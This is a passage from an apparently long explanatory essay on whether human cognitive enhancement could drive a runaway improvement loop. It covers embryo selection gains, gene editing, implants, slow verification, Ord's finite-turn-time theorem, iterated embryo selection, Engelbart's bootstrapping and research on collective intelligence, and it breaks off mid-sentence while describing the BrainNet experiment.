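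The law has exceptions, and any serious proposal for strong enhancement has to rely on at least one of them. The simplest is new resources, such as abundant food and electric power. The brain uses roughly 400 kilocalories a day. A change that raised this by a quarter might have starved someone in a bad winter 50,000 years ago, but today about one extra banana a day would supply the energy.

Another exception arises because natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, while people care about other things. Someone might gladly accept a change that made them more intelligent but less fertile, although evolution would have eliminated it.

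People can also select more strongly than nature did. Every generation acquires new mutations, many of them slightly harmful. A variant that lowers IQ by a small fraction of a point hardly affects how many children its carriers have, so natural selection removes it very slowly, and everyone carries many such variants. Parents or doctors who choose between embryos can select against thousands of these variants at once.

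Benson-Tilsen adds that evolution may at some stage have selected against very high intelligence, and that engineers may think of designs that no series of small mutations would produce.

Algernon's law can suggest where large gains might be found, but not how large they would be or what drawbacks they would have. Its list of exceptions is also so long that almost any success could be explained afterwards as one of them. The law is most useful as a reason to doubt that a simple pill could make healthy people much cleverer without side effects.

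### Choosing one embryo from several

Embryo selection relies on the exception for stronger selection. A clinic tests the DNA of each embryo from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and calculates its polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents choose the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain over an average embryo depends on three quantities.

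1. The first is the accuracy of the score. If it explains 12% of the variation in IQ, its correlation with IQ is the square root of 0.12, or about 0.35. Its predictions then have a standard deviation of 0.35 × 15, or 5.2 IQ points, across the population.
2. The second is the spread among siblings. About half of all genetic variation lies between families and half within them, so the spread shrinks by the square root of a half, to 3.7 points.
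3. The third is the number of embryos. On average, the best of five lies 1.16 standard deviations above the mean and the best of ten lies 1.54 above it. With ten embryos, the gain is therefore 1.54 × 3.7, or 5.7 points.

As a formula, where R² is the share of variation that the score explains and i is the average lead of the best embryo in standard deviations:

gain = i × 15 × √(R²/2)

| Embryos to choose from | Score explains 5% | Score explains 12% |
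|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 2.1 points |
| 5 | 2.8 points | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 3.6 points | 5.7 points |
| 100 | 5.9 points | 9.2 points |

Extra embryos soon stop helping much. Ten times as many embryos, 100 instead of 10, raise the gain by only about 60%.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated that selecting embryos with the polygenic scores of that time would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average. The formula gives nearly the same figure for five embryos and a score that explains 5% of the variation. Scores have since improved. Benson-Tilsen cites one in a public database that explains more than 12%, which would raise the gain from five embryos to about 4.3 points.

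A real couple would probably gain less. The scores come from comparing unrelated people, whose genes partly reflect the kind of home they grew up in. Embryos from the same parents would grow up in the same home, so that part of the prediction doesn't help in choosing between them. If it accounts for half of the 12%, the gain falls to 3.0 points with five embryos and 4.0 with ten. Some embryos also fail to develop after transfer, and the parents then have to use their second choice.

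Sellers have quoted larger figures. In October 2024 the *Guardian* reported that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, had told prospective customers to expect a gain of more than six IQ points, and that it charged up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos. With that many embryos, the formula allows a gain of about 6.5 points even after the correction for family background. But couples rarely have close to 100 embryos, and with five the same score would give about half that gain. A seller's figure means little without the number of embryos and the score's accuracy among siblings.

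The result for any one child is also very uncertain. The IQs of siblings typically have a standard deviation of more than 10 points, and the scores can't predict most of that variation. Even with an average gain of 4.3 points, the selected child would have a lower IQ than an unselected sibling about four times in ten. All these figures are predictions, because parents have been choosing embryos this way for only a few years and none of the children has grown up.

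### Gene editing

Selection can only choose among the combinations of variants that two parents produce. Gene editing could in principle add variants that neither parent has, but no one has yet used it to raise a person's intelligence. Each known variant has such a small effect that an editor would have to make many changes. Polygenic scores also often identify a stretch of DNA that correlates with intelligence without showing which variant in it causes the correlation, so some edits would do nothing.

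Editing genes in adults presents further problems. An editing tool has to reach a large share of the brain's cells, and it can damage their DNA. Many of the relevant genes act while the brain is developing, so editing them in adulthood would be too late. Benson-Tilsen puts an "optimistic ceiling" on editing in adults at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. A tenth of that would be comparable to the best average effects of stimulants, but nobody has shown that even that much is possible.

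### Implants

A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, or writes signals to it, through electrodes or other sensors. Most people who have received an implanted one have paralysis or another serious condition, and the device replaces an ability they have lost. For example, *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz et al., 2025) studied people who had severe difficulty speaking. It decoded sentences they only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. This could greatly help someone who can't speak, but healthy people can already say what they think faster and with fewer errors.

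Even a faster connection to a computer might not improve thinking much. Benson-Tilsen argues that programmers don't know how to write code that would transform brain signals in ways useful to the brain. He sees more promise in using electronics to connect distant parts of the same brain, whose neurons could learn to use the links. He reasons that communication between distant regions is probably important for intelligence because white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, consumes a lot of space and energy. It makes up about a tenth of a rodent's brain and half of a human's. Metal wires and optical fibres are faster than nerve fibres and take up less room.

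Benson-Tilsen estimates that current brain implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and that a major effect on problem-solving would probably require more than a million. Neuralink's first human implant had 1,024 electrodes. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, which might be acceptable for a patient with a thousand electrodes but not for a healthy person with a million. Neurons often send signals back to the cells that signal to them. This feedback may matter for learning, and ordinary electrodes do not carry it.

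The figure of a million connections is a guess, and no experiment supports it. The useful number could be lower, or the brain might make little use of extra connections, however many there were. Animal experiments could help settle this if researchers could implant the electrodes without destroying the tissue they were meant to connect.

### The case for much larger gains

Benson-Tilsen wants there to be many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above average, which he puts at about one person in a trillion, because he thinks today's researchers can't solve the philosophical problems of making advanced AI safe. If Anyone Builds It's *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page that tries to bring scientists and funders together, gives a similar reason for a more modest aim, suggesting that people "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might be enough.

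Measured against seven standard deviations, Benson-Tilsen dismisses drugs, brain training and memory techniques as "weaksauce", and the trials give him no reason to reconsider. His survey goes through several more ambitious methods:

- Engineers might try whole brain emulation. But neuroscientists know little about the processes in neurons that last more than about five seconds, and Benson-Tilsen thinks that partial success could produce dangerous AI.
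- Surgeons might transplant more than 100 million neurons grown in a laboratory. Nobody yet knows how to grow neurons of high enough quality, and the new tissue might not connect properly with the old.
- Doctors might give adults the signalling molecules that make children's brains so quick to learn. The brain may have lost some of the necessary connections for good by adulthood.

He calls germline engineering, which means creating a child from a cell with a carefully chosen genome, "the way that will work". The calculation is similar to the one for embryo selection, but the score shifts much more. If a score correlates with IQ at about one-third, raising it by 10 standard deviations should raise IQ by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. No couple could achieve that by choosing once among their embryos, so it would take many edits or several rounds of selection in the laboratory. The main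 bottleneck is the cell's epigenetic state, the chemical marks that control which genes are active. Scientists don't fully know which state a cell needs for healthy development, or how to produce it.

These estimates come from one advocate, who describes the figures in his summary table as made up. His calculation yields 3.3 standard deviations, less than half his target of seven. Reaching the target would require better scores, stronger selection or exceptionally able parents.

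The calculation also goes well beyond anything researchers have observed. The highest scorer among eight billion people is probably a little over six standard deviations above average, so no living person is at 10. The prediction assumes that the effects of thousands of helpful variants keep adding up in a combination that has never existed. One reason to take the idea seriously is that breeders have used the same logic to push farm animals far outside their original range. But many of those animals have suffered worse health, as Algernon's law would suggest.

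### Do enhanced people invent better enhancements?

No method of improving the brain has yet made people measurably better at inventing further methods, though hardly anyone has tried to measure this. Most trials use tests that last minutes. The test closest to research is the knapsack problem, and the drugs made people worse at searching for solutions to it. Education raises general ability and provides the knowledge that inventors need, but researchers have already gained most of its benefits.

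The best argument that small gains could still matter is that they would produce many more exceptional people. If embryo selection raised the average IQ of a whole generation by 4 points, the number of people above 145 would more than double, from about 1.3 per thousand to 3.1. If that doubled the number of first-rate researchers, research might speed up considerably, though by less than double if their work partly overlapped. But nearly all parents would have to use IVF, and the benefits would not come until the children grew up.

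A very small benefit could already exist unnoticed. Suppose a stimulant raised the output of everyone working on its successor by 2%, too little for any of these trials to detect. A ten-year project would then finish about ten weeks early.

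## How long does it take to find out whether an enhancement works?

An enhancement that adds 2% to a researcher's output is of little use to the next designer if nobody can tell that it worked. Checking whether an enhancement worked is the verification step of the improvement loop. According to the slow-verification explanation, this step takes years when the enhancement is tested on a person, and greater intelligence does little to shorten it.

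In *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly makes a similar, more general argument against a sudden Singularity. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading everything scientists have published, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Someone has to run the experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Simulations help, but people still have to check them against real cells, and that takes as long as the cells' own processes do.

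Kelly was writing about superhuman AI, and he accepts that it would speed up science. A cleverer experimenter can skip experiments that are bound to fail and run others side by side. A project that needs ten five-year experiments in a row takes 50 years. Someone brilliant enough to need only two of them would finish in ten years, but each experiment would still take five. The argument is stronger for human enhancement than for most of science, because the experimental subjects live as long as the experimenters.

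### What a trial has to rule out

People who score higher on an intelligence test after trying a new enhancement may have improved through practice, since most people do better the second time they take a test. If the enhancement is a drug, researchers can account for this within weeks by giving the same tests to a comparison group. Implants take longer to test because people have to train with the device before it can help them, and the comparison group then needs an equal amount of some other training.

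Expectation can also raise scores. *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement* describes an experiment by Foroughi and colleagues in which everyone did one hour of memory training. Those who expected it to make them more intelligent scored higher on reasoning afterwards than those who expected nothing in particular. In other experiments in the same paper, expectation changed only how well people thought they had done.

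Even people who know that a treatment is fake may improve. *Supporting Visual Working Memory in Healthy Aging* reports a three-week trial in which older adults who knowingly took inert pills improved on tests of memory span and selective attention, while those who took no pills showed no significant change. A comparison group therefore needs a dummy treatment, which is easy to arrange for a drug. For an implant, it would mean brain surgery on healthy people who get no working device. For embryo selection, a clinic would have to pick embryos at random for half the parents and tell none of them which group they were in, because parents who believe their child is gifted may raise the child differently. Few couples who have paid for the best embryo would agree to these conditions.

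A gain may also be real but limited to the test, as in the two-year memory study by Watrin and colleagues. To find out whether an enhancement makes people better researchers, someone has to follow their work and wait for the results. Testing too early could also miss a real benefit. An *FAQ* arguing for reprogenetics, the deliberate choice or alteration of a child's genome, suggests that an adult whose brain had improved might need months or years to develop the new ways of thinking that the improvement made possible.

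Side effects may take decades to appear. The philosopher Robert Sparrow points out in *In vitro eugenics* (2013) that nobody will know whether IVF is safe until a generation of IVF children has lived out its natural lifespan. Louise Brown, the first of them, was born in 1978 and is now 48. Millions of parents have used IVF without waiting for the answer, so people don't always insist on complete verification.

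Finally, an enhancement could change users' characters, making them more driven, less sociable or more certain of their own opinions, and an IQ test would not detect this. Such changes matter for the improvement loop because the enhanced people have to want to design the next enhancement, and to do it carefully. Overconfidence would be especially damaging because it would also distort their reports of how well the enhancement was working.

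The times below are rough estimates for a trial that starts with a finished product and goes smoothly.

| What could mislead | Drug | Implant | Genetic change in an embryo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Weeks | Months | Years, until the child can take tests |
| Expectation | Weeks | Months, with dummy surgery | 5 to 20 years |
| Gain on the test alone | 1 to 5 years | 2 to 5 years | 20 to 30 years |
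| Late side effects | 10 years or more | 10 years or more | A lifetime |
| Change of character | Months to years | Months to years | 15 to 25 years |

Developing the product also takes time. The *FAQ* estimates that each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes in an implant may take several years of research. Going from about a thousand electrodes to a million takes three such increases. At three years each, nine years would pass before anyone could start to test whether a million electrodes improve thinking.

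### How many people a trial needs

Small gains are also hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose that an enhancement raises IQ by 3 points, and researchers compare a group that has it with a group that doesn't. They want an 80% chance of detecting the gain (the "power" of the trial). They also want no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is

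n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15/3)² = 392

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and the 3 is the gain in points. Because the formula squares the ratio of the standard deviation to the gain, detecting a gain of 1 point instead of 3 takes nine times as many people, about 3,500 in each group. Detecting a gain of 15 points takes 16 in each group.

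Researchers can reduce these numbers by testing everyone beforehand. If scores before and after the trial have a correlation of 0.8, about 140 people in each group are enough to detect the 3-point gain. Testing beforehand isn't possible for a genetic change, because embryos can't take IQ tests. Comparing children with their unselected siblings would reduce the numbers somewhat.

Detecting rare harms requires larger groups. If an enhancement causes a serious illness in one user in 1,000, a trial with 392 users has only about a one in three chance of including at least one case. Raising that chance to 95% would require about 3,000 users, and researchers would have to follow them long enough for the illness to appear.

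A trial with 80% power misses a real improvement one time in five. If designers produced five real improvements and tested each in such a trial, the chance of detecting all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so designers who discarded every enhancement that failed its trial would probably discard at least one that worked.

Sample size mainly affects the cost of a trial. A well-funded project can enrol 800 people at once, and a trial of a strong enhancement needs far fewer. Neither a larger gain nor more participants would shorten the wait for late side effects to appear or for a child to grow up.

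### Why a minimum turn time rules out infinite growth

A delay of this kind changes the mathematics of an intelligence explosion. The standard growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so each gain immediately starts to produce further gains. Ord argues that real improvement loops move in steps, and he makes the generation time a separate part of the model. He compares these loops to the howl when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. The sound has to travel back to the microphone before it can get louder again, so the volume rises in steps. If the microphone and loudspeaker are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, which is short enough for a smooth curve to be a good approximation, whereas each step of embryo selection would last decades.

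Suppose each turn of the enhancement loop takes at least 25 years. At most four turns then fit in a century, and each adds a finite amount of ability, so ability is still finite at the end of the century. The same reasoning applies to any other minimum above zero and any other date. A loop with a fixed minimum turn time therefore cannot reach a vertical asymptote, a date by which ability has passed every finite level, however fast the gain per turn grows.

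Ord proves a more general theorem. Ability reaches a vertical asymptote if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- the turn times add up to a finite total (T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite);
- the gains add up to an infinite total (ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite).

Infinitely many turns fit into a finite time only if they shorten quickly enough. Turns of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to two years. Turns of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so only finitely many fit before any given date, although more than 12,000 fit into the first ten years.

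The gains can shrink, though, as long as they still add up to infinity. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do, but if each gain is half the one before (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on), ability never rises by more than 2.

Exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. In Ord's example, a loop's turn times shrink as 1/n while each turn multiplies ability by 2 to the power of its present level. The gains are enormous, but there is no asymptote. If the turn times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, there is an asymptote even when the gains shrink as 1/n. Chalmers's machine designers, who double their speed with each new version, meet both conditions. People fail the condition on turn times, however much they gain in each turn, because they have to grow up before they can design anything.

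Growth can still be fast. Suppose that ability starts at 1 and each 25-year turn adds the square of its current level. Ability rises to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806, all within a century. Such growth eventually overtakes every exponential, although it never becomes infinite. The continuous version of the same rule would reach infinity after 25 years. The theorem therefore rules out the most extreme kind of explosion, but we can't use it to predict how much ability will rise in practice.

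Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time of any improvement loop could get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that AI research would speed up while its generations were getting shorter, then settle into steady exponential growth once they could get no shorter. The minimum generation time for human enhancement is much longer.

### A century of 20% gains

The effect of turn time is easiest to see when the gain per turn is constant, so each turn in the table raises ability by 20%.

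| Time per turn | Turns in 100 years | Ability after 100 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 4 | 2.1 |
| 10 years | 10 | 6.2 |
| 5 years | 20 | 38 |
| 1 year | 100 | 83 million |
| 6 months | 200 | 6.9 quadrillion |

If each turn brings the same proportional gain, ability roughly doubles in a century with 25-year turns and rises almost seven quadrillionfold with six-month turns. Two enhancement methods that look equally good in a single trial can therefore have very different long-term results, depending on how soon their users can produce the next enhancement.

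The last figure is impossible for a brain, so at least one of the assumptions behind it must be wrong. The weakest is that 20% gains can continue indefinitely. A brain has limited space, energy and signalling speed. Embryo selection can bring no further gains once an embryo carries the better version of every available variant. Long before turn 200, designers would have used up the easy improvements, and each new one would bring less. Six months is also too short for verification. A trial of that length might show that a drug improves memory without immediate harm, but not that the drug is safe for ten years.

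### Have enhancements had enough time?

The explanation fits genetic enhancement well. Gwern writes in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that the first baby from embryo selection with polygenic scores for several traits was born in mid-2020. The oldest such child is therefore about six, and this loop hasn't been completed once. The absence of an explosion so far is almost no evidence about how large the loop's returns would be. Implants for healthy people are at a similarly early stage.

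Drugs and brain training can be tested quickly. Methylphenidate has been on sale since the 1950s, and a trial of its effect on memory or attention takes weeks. Many trials of working memory training last less than two months. Researchers have had time for many rounds of testing and improvement with both methods, so slow verification can't be the main reason the gains are still small.

Slow verification is therefore a good explanation for why the methods that might produce large gains have been slow to start, but it doesn't explain much about why the methods already in use are weak. It also explains little about software and other tools outside the body, which people can often test in days. Even for genes and implants, the explanation holds only if there is no reliable way to shorten the wait for results.

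### Trying it on oneself

Someone can try a new drug tonight without a trial, a comparison group or approval, but people are poor judges of their own improvement. *The Mindset of Intelligence Is Not a Contributor of Placebo Effects* describes an "illusory placebo effect", in which people perceive the improvement they expected even though objective tests don't show it. In one study cited in *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies*, most of the older participants believed that training had helped them, but the group had not improved significantly.

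Taking IQ tests at home would be a slow way to find out whether a drug works. If a test has a typical error of 3 points, the difference between two sittings has a typical error of more than 4, which is larger than a 3-point gain. A person would need about 16 sittings with the drug and 16 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Each sitting would need new questions, and by the end practice would probably have affected the scores more than the drug.

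False successes then build up. Someone who tested 40 useless substances at the usual 5% significance level would, on average, find one that appeared helpful by chance and one that appeared harmful. They would keep the one that seemed to help and add the next apparent success to it. After several rounds they might be taking a mixture of useless drugs, with whatever side effects the combination had. Sharing results with thousands of other users would reduce the random error, but not the bias from their shared expectation that the drugs work.

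### Relying on early signs

Another shortcut is to measure something that changes soon and tends to correlate with intelligence, such as reaction time, brain activity or a young child's vocabulary. Doctors similarly measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes.

Working memory training shows how an early measure can mislead. It improved working memory but left reasoning almost unchanged, even though the two abilities correlate so closely that working memory had seemed an excellent early sign of better reasoning. People in the general population who have more of one ability usually have more of the other, but that doesn't show that raising one will raise the other.

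The error grows when designers repeatedly rely on the same early measure, such as a brain scan or vocabulary score. In each round they favour changes that improve the measure, including any that do nothing for thinking. After ten rounds, the results might be excellent even though ability had barely improved. To prevent this, someone would have to check the measure against adult achievement from time to time, which would still mean waiting for the people measured to grow up.

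Early signs are more useful for judging safety. Sparrow expects scientists to examine the chromosomes and chemical marks of laboratory-made eggs and sperm before anyone uses them to make a baby. These checks could catch major faults within days, but they would not reveal an effect that appears only in middle age.

### Learning from people already alive

There is a more powerful shortcut for genes. The *FAQ* argues that genetic enhancement may not need a complete test on new children because natural variation already provides the data. Billions of people carry different combinations of the relevant variants, and researchers can now measure the abilities of the many who are adults. There is no comparable body of data for implants or brain drugs. According to the *FAQ*, someone who tries a new procedure on one volunteer waits a year and gets one data point.

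This reply is partly right. Scientists can check today whether a score predicts which of two adult siblings has the higher IQ, without waiting 20 years for a newborn to grow up. Such a test is good evidence about a choice among five ordinary embryos, because the chosen child's combination of genes will be much like those of people already in the data.

The evidence weakens as designers move further beyond the people it describes. About 95% of people have IQs between 70 and 130, and a formula that fits them well may fail for a child whose predicted IQ is 185, just as a formula for children's growth would fail to predict height at age 40. Many studies use years of schooling because it is easy to record, but a score derived from it would also select for patience with school.

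Animal experiments could expose some of these problems. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* recommends applying strong selection to animals to see what happens when a polygenic score is pushed far in one step. Mice mature in about two months and live for two or three years, so effects on health and fertility would show up quickly. But as the *FAQ* acknowledges, no measure of animal intelligence carries over well to people. Researchers could therefore learn about an enhancement's safety from such tests, but not whether it would make someone a better scientist.

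### Several generations before one birth

The most ambitious shortcut avoids waiting for children to grow up between rounds of selection. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), a post from a research institute concerned with AI safety, dates the first description of "iterated embryo selection" to 2009. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They expected ordinary embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, and thought that the iterated form could produce very large changes. A blog post, *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), quotes their four steps:

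1. Test a number of embryos and select those with the best genetic scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, which mature in six months or less.
3. Combine the new sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large.

Only then would a woman carry one of the embryos. Sparrow, who calls the process "in vitro eugenics", estimated that each round would take four to six months. Sperm take about 70 days to form in the body, and perhaps half that in a laboratory. Eggs may need up to six months. A new embryo needs seven days before scientists can take stem cells from it, and growing enough of those cells takes at least another 28 days. At that pace, ten years would allow 20 to 30 generations. Gwern imagines about a dozen rounds.

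No laboratory can do this yet, because nobody has shown how to make mature human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Japanese researchers made mouse eggs this way in 2016, and the resulting pups were healthy and fertile. Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (June 2026) announced that the company had turned human blood cells into immature eggs, which it still has to grow to maturity. EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* reports similar partial success with sperm. *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (Delange, 2026) warns that scientific and safety problems remain despite claims of laboratory-made human sperm.

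Repeated embryo selection could produce large gains if it worked. Choosing the best of ten embryos with a score that explains 12% of the variation in IQ adds about 5.7 points. Ten rounds would add 57 points if the embryos continued to differ as much, but they would become more alike, so later rounds would add less.

Errors multiply over rounds in the same way. If family background accounts for half of the score's predictive power, the true gain per round is 4.0 points instead of 5.7. An error of 1.7 points in one round would hardly matter, and a trial would need more than 1,200 people in each group to detect it. After ten rounds the error is 17 points. A livestock breeder would notice the slower progress, because breeders can examine each generation of adult animals before choosing the next parents. A laboratory that works only with cells would miss it, because the scores would still rise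 exactly as planned.

Biological faults can build up too. Growing cells in a dish may alter their epigenetic marks. Sparrow warns that changes too small to matter in one round might accumulate until the embryos were unsafe. If 2% of healthy cell lines acquired a lasting hidden fault in each round, 18% would have one after ten rounds. Sparrow sees some reason for hope, because the body normally resets most of these marks when it makes eggs and sperm, and embryos with the worst faults would not survive to the next round.

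Strong selection also reduces genetic variety. If the process starts with few donors, the later embryos will be close relatives and more likely to inherit two copies of variants that are harmful only in pairs. Shulman and Bostrom suggest using many donors or selecting partly against such variants. Using many donors would make the child less closely related to its intended parents, and selecting against harmful variants would leave less selection for intelligence. Gwern adds that selecting too hard in each round can discard useful variants, which only new donors could bring back.

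Iterated selection would therefore increase the improvement from each cycle without making the cycle much shorter. Ten rounds of six months take five years. Pregnancy and 20 years of growing up bring the total to about 26 years before the enhanced person can help design anything. Three such cycles would take most of a century, though each might bring a larger gain than any existing enhancement has produced. This could transform science over several generations but could not produce a takeoff within a few years.

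A laboratory could create an improved set of embryos every year, using better genetic scores and cell biology, without waiting for its first children to grow up. Progress would be faster, but it would come from ordinary scientists rather than from the people they were creating. If the method had a flaw that appeared only at age 20, about 20 annual groups of children would already have it when the oldest fell ill.

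## Does linking people together produce a group that keeps getting smarter?

People can improve the links between them without waiting for a child to grow up. A team can write a messaging program in the morning, try it in the afternoon and use it the next day to plan a better one. If linked people think better together, and use that ability to improve their links, they could repeat the cycle many times a year. In the 1960s, a research team in California set out to do this.

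### Engelbart's plan

Douglas Engelbart was an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, argued that lack of intelligence was probably not what held people back when they faced complex problems. Nobody tackles such problems with a bare brain. People rely on four kinds of help:

- artifacts, meaning physical objects, including tools for handling symbols;
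- language, which includes the concepts people use to divide up the world;
- methodology, the procedures and strategies by which they organise their work;
- training in how to use the other three.

Engelbart treated a trained person and these aids as a single system, and expected an improvement in one part to lead to improvements in the rest. For example, writers who can move paragraphs around on a screen can draft in a different order, but they need a new method and some practice to benefit. He thought the total gain might compare with the gain in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing ships.

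Engelbart's strategy, which he called "bootstrapping", was to take the quickest gains first and use the extra effectiveness to pursue the next ones. He expected the quickest gains to come from giving each person constant use of a computer with a screen and developing new methods for using it. He wanted to start with computer programmers, who could then build better tools for themselves. Bootstrapping is recursive self-improvement of a team and its tools, with no change to anyone's brain.

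Funding for Engelbart's laboratory began in 1963. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, everyone there worked in the new way, including managers and support staff. In December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the results to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. They saw a mouse, text being edited on a screen, documents joined by links, and a video conference. Engelbart later described such inventions as "secondary derivatives" of his larger plan, in which the computer was only a supporting tool.

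No runaway followed. The laboratory lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

### Why the tools did not take off

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, used this history to test the idea of a sudden takeoff. He imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve those same tools, and repeats this so many times and so quickly that it could more or less take over the world. In *Friendly Teams*, he argued that Engelbart's team should have been an ideal candidate for an UberTool, because it had a head start on one of the most powerful technologies of the century, a skilled staff and a good idea of what the tools would look like. Yet the tools did not make the team radically productive, "even at the task of improving their tools".

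Hanson doubts that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software. He thinks an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tool.

Suppose that a set of tools needs 5,000 small improvements before it works well, and that each user discovers ten a year. A team of 20 would need 25 years. If its own tools doubled its productivity from the start, it would still need more than 12. A community of 10,000 ordinary users could find the same number in under three weeks, or perhaps a few months if many of their discoveries overlapped. These numbers are invented, but they show how a large community can outpace a small team with better tools.

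Other explanations concern the market. The computer scientist Alan Kay, quoted in *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision*, said that Engelbart was trying to make a violin and that most people don't want to learn the violin. Engelbart cared more about making tools that rewarded practice than about making them easy to use. His team typed with one hand on a small keyboard that required pressing several keys at once, and hardly anyone else wanted to learn it.

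The essay accepts this explanation for ordinary consumers but not for professionals, who often master difficult equipment. It argues that employers want the best performance from worker and machine together, and can often get it more cheaply by improving the machine and hiring less skilled people. Its author saw investment banks do this in derivatives trading, where they moved the knowledge needed to price a deal from traders into software. A reader objected that a demanding task doesn't require a demanding interface, since a pilot landing a plane needs controls that are as simple as possible.

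Both market explanations help explain why Engelbart's tools spread slowly, but not why his own staff did not speed up, since they had already learned the tools and had jobs that required them. If bootstrapping had raised the team's output by just 5% every three months, the team would have been seven times as productive after ten years, and outsiders would probably have noticed. Hanson's explanation covers both the tools' slow spread and the team's failure to speed up. However, this is a single case, and it ended early because the team lost its funding.

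A more favourable reading is that Engelbart succeeded, but much more slowly than he had hoped. Billions of people now use linked documents, shared screens and video calls, and the engineers who improve these tools use them every day. The feedback loop did work, with millions of people supplying the small insights, which fits Hanson's diagnosis well. But the process took half a century and spread its benefits across the whole economy, so no single group pulled far ahead.

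### Do groups have an intelligence of their own?

Engelbart assumed that better tools and methods would make a team more capable at almost everything. Researchers dispute whether teams have such a general ability. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor general intelligence. In *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for a similar factor in teams. They tested 699 people in 192 groups of two to five on solving puzzles, negotiating, brainstorming and making moral decisions together.

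Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on the others. This common factor, called *c*, had little to do with the members' average intelligence or the cleverest member's. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading other people's feelings and shared speaking turns more equally.

Critics soon questioned whether *c* exists. *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Credé and Howardson, 2017) argued that there was not yet enough evidence for it. Credé told Hunt (2017) that a team's success depends on too many things, such as leadership and communication, for one general factor to predict it. *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (Woolley, Kim and Malone, 2018) defended the original finding.

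Later results are mixed. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined data on 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on a separate task, which means *c* accounts for about 7% of the variation in that performance. The correlation for members' own IQ was only 0.06, but *High-performing teams* points out that this figure came from five samples, too few for a reliable estimate. In the largest analysis, *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) pooled 1,356 groups and found a more complicated structure of three related abilities: collective memory, attention and reasoning.

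Two of the negative findings matter especially for networks. *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* describes an experiment in which people collaborated through a text-based online tool. Groups that did well on one task were no more likely to do well on another, so *c* may partly reflect skill at talking face to face. *High-performing teams* summarises a separate review that found a single factor only for well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles. Planning and creative tasks did not fit the pattern, and inventing a better way to work together is much more like those tasks than a logic puzzle.

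Even if *c* is real, it measures how groups compare with each other, not whether a group can keep improving. With a correlation of 0.26, a group one standard deviation above average on *c* should do about 0.26 standard deviations better than average on a new task, or about 4 points on an IQ scale. A manager could get part of this gain by choosing more perceptive members and making sure everyone speaks, but doing the same again the next year would add little.

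### What a group gains by pooling its judgments

Some benefits of a group don't depend on any special group ability. If several people estimate the same quantity and their errors are independent, many of the errors cancel out in the average. The typical error of the average, as a fraction of one person's error, is

√((1 + (n − 1)q) / n)

Here n is the number of people and q is the correlation between any two people's errors. When q is zero, 100 people reduce the error to a tenth of one person's. But people who read the same books and attend the same schools make many of the same mistakes. If q is 0.25, most of the benefit comes from the first few people. Four people reduce the error to 66% of one person's, 100 people to 51%, and no number of people can reduce it below 50%.

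Linking people can even make this worse, because people who talk to each other start to share mistakes. Coordination also gets harder quickly as a group grows. A group of five contains 10 pairs of people who may need to understand each other, while a group of 50 contains 1,225. Large organisations limit this difficulty by dividing the work and letting most members ignore each other, so they use only a small fraction of the possible links.

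### Links from brain to brain

Some people hope to avoid the time and effort of talking by connecting brains directly. The first human experiment dates from 2013. Rao, Stocco and colleagues (2014), in *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans*, had six people play a computer game in cooperating pairs. One player imagined a movement, and electrodes on the scalp detected the change in brain activity. A computer sent the signal over the internet to a magnetic coil on the other player's head, and a pulse from the coil made that player's hand move. A later experiment used a similar link for a version of Twenty Questions, in which one person identified an object from the other's yes-or-no answers.

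Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2019), in *BrainNet*, connected three people at a time. Five groups played a game like Tetris, in which the players had to decide whether to rotate a falling block. Two "senders" could see the gap that the block had to fill. The "receiver", who controlled the block, could not. Each trial went as follows:

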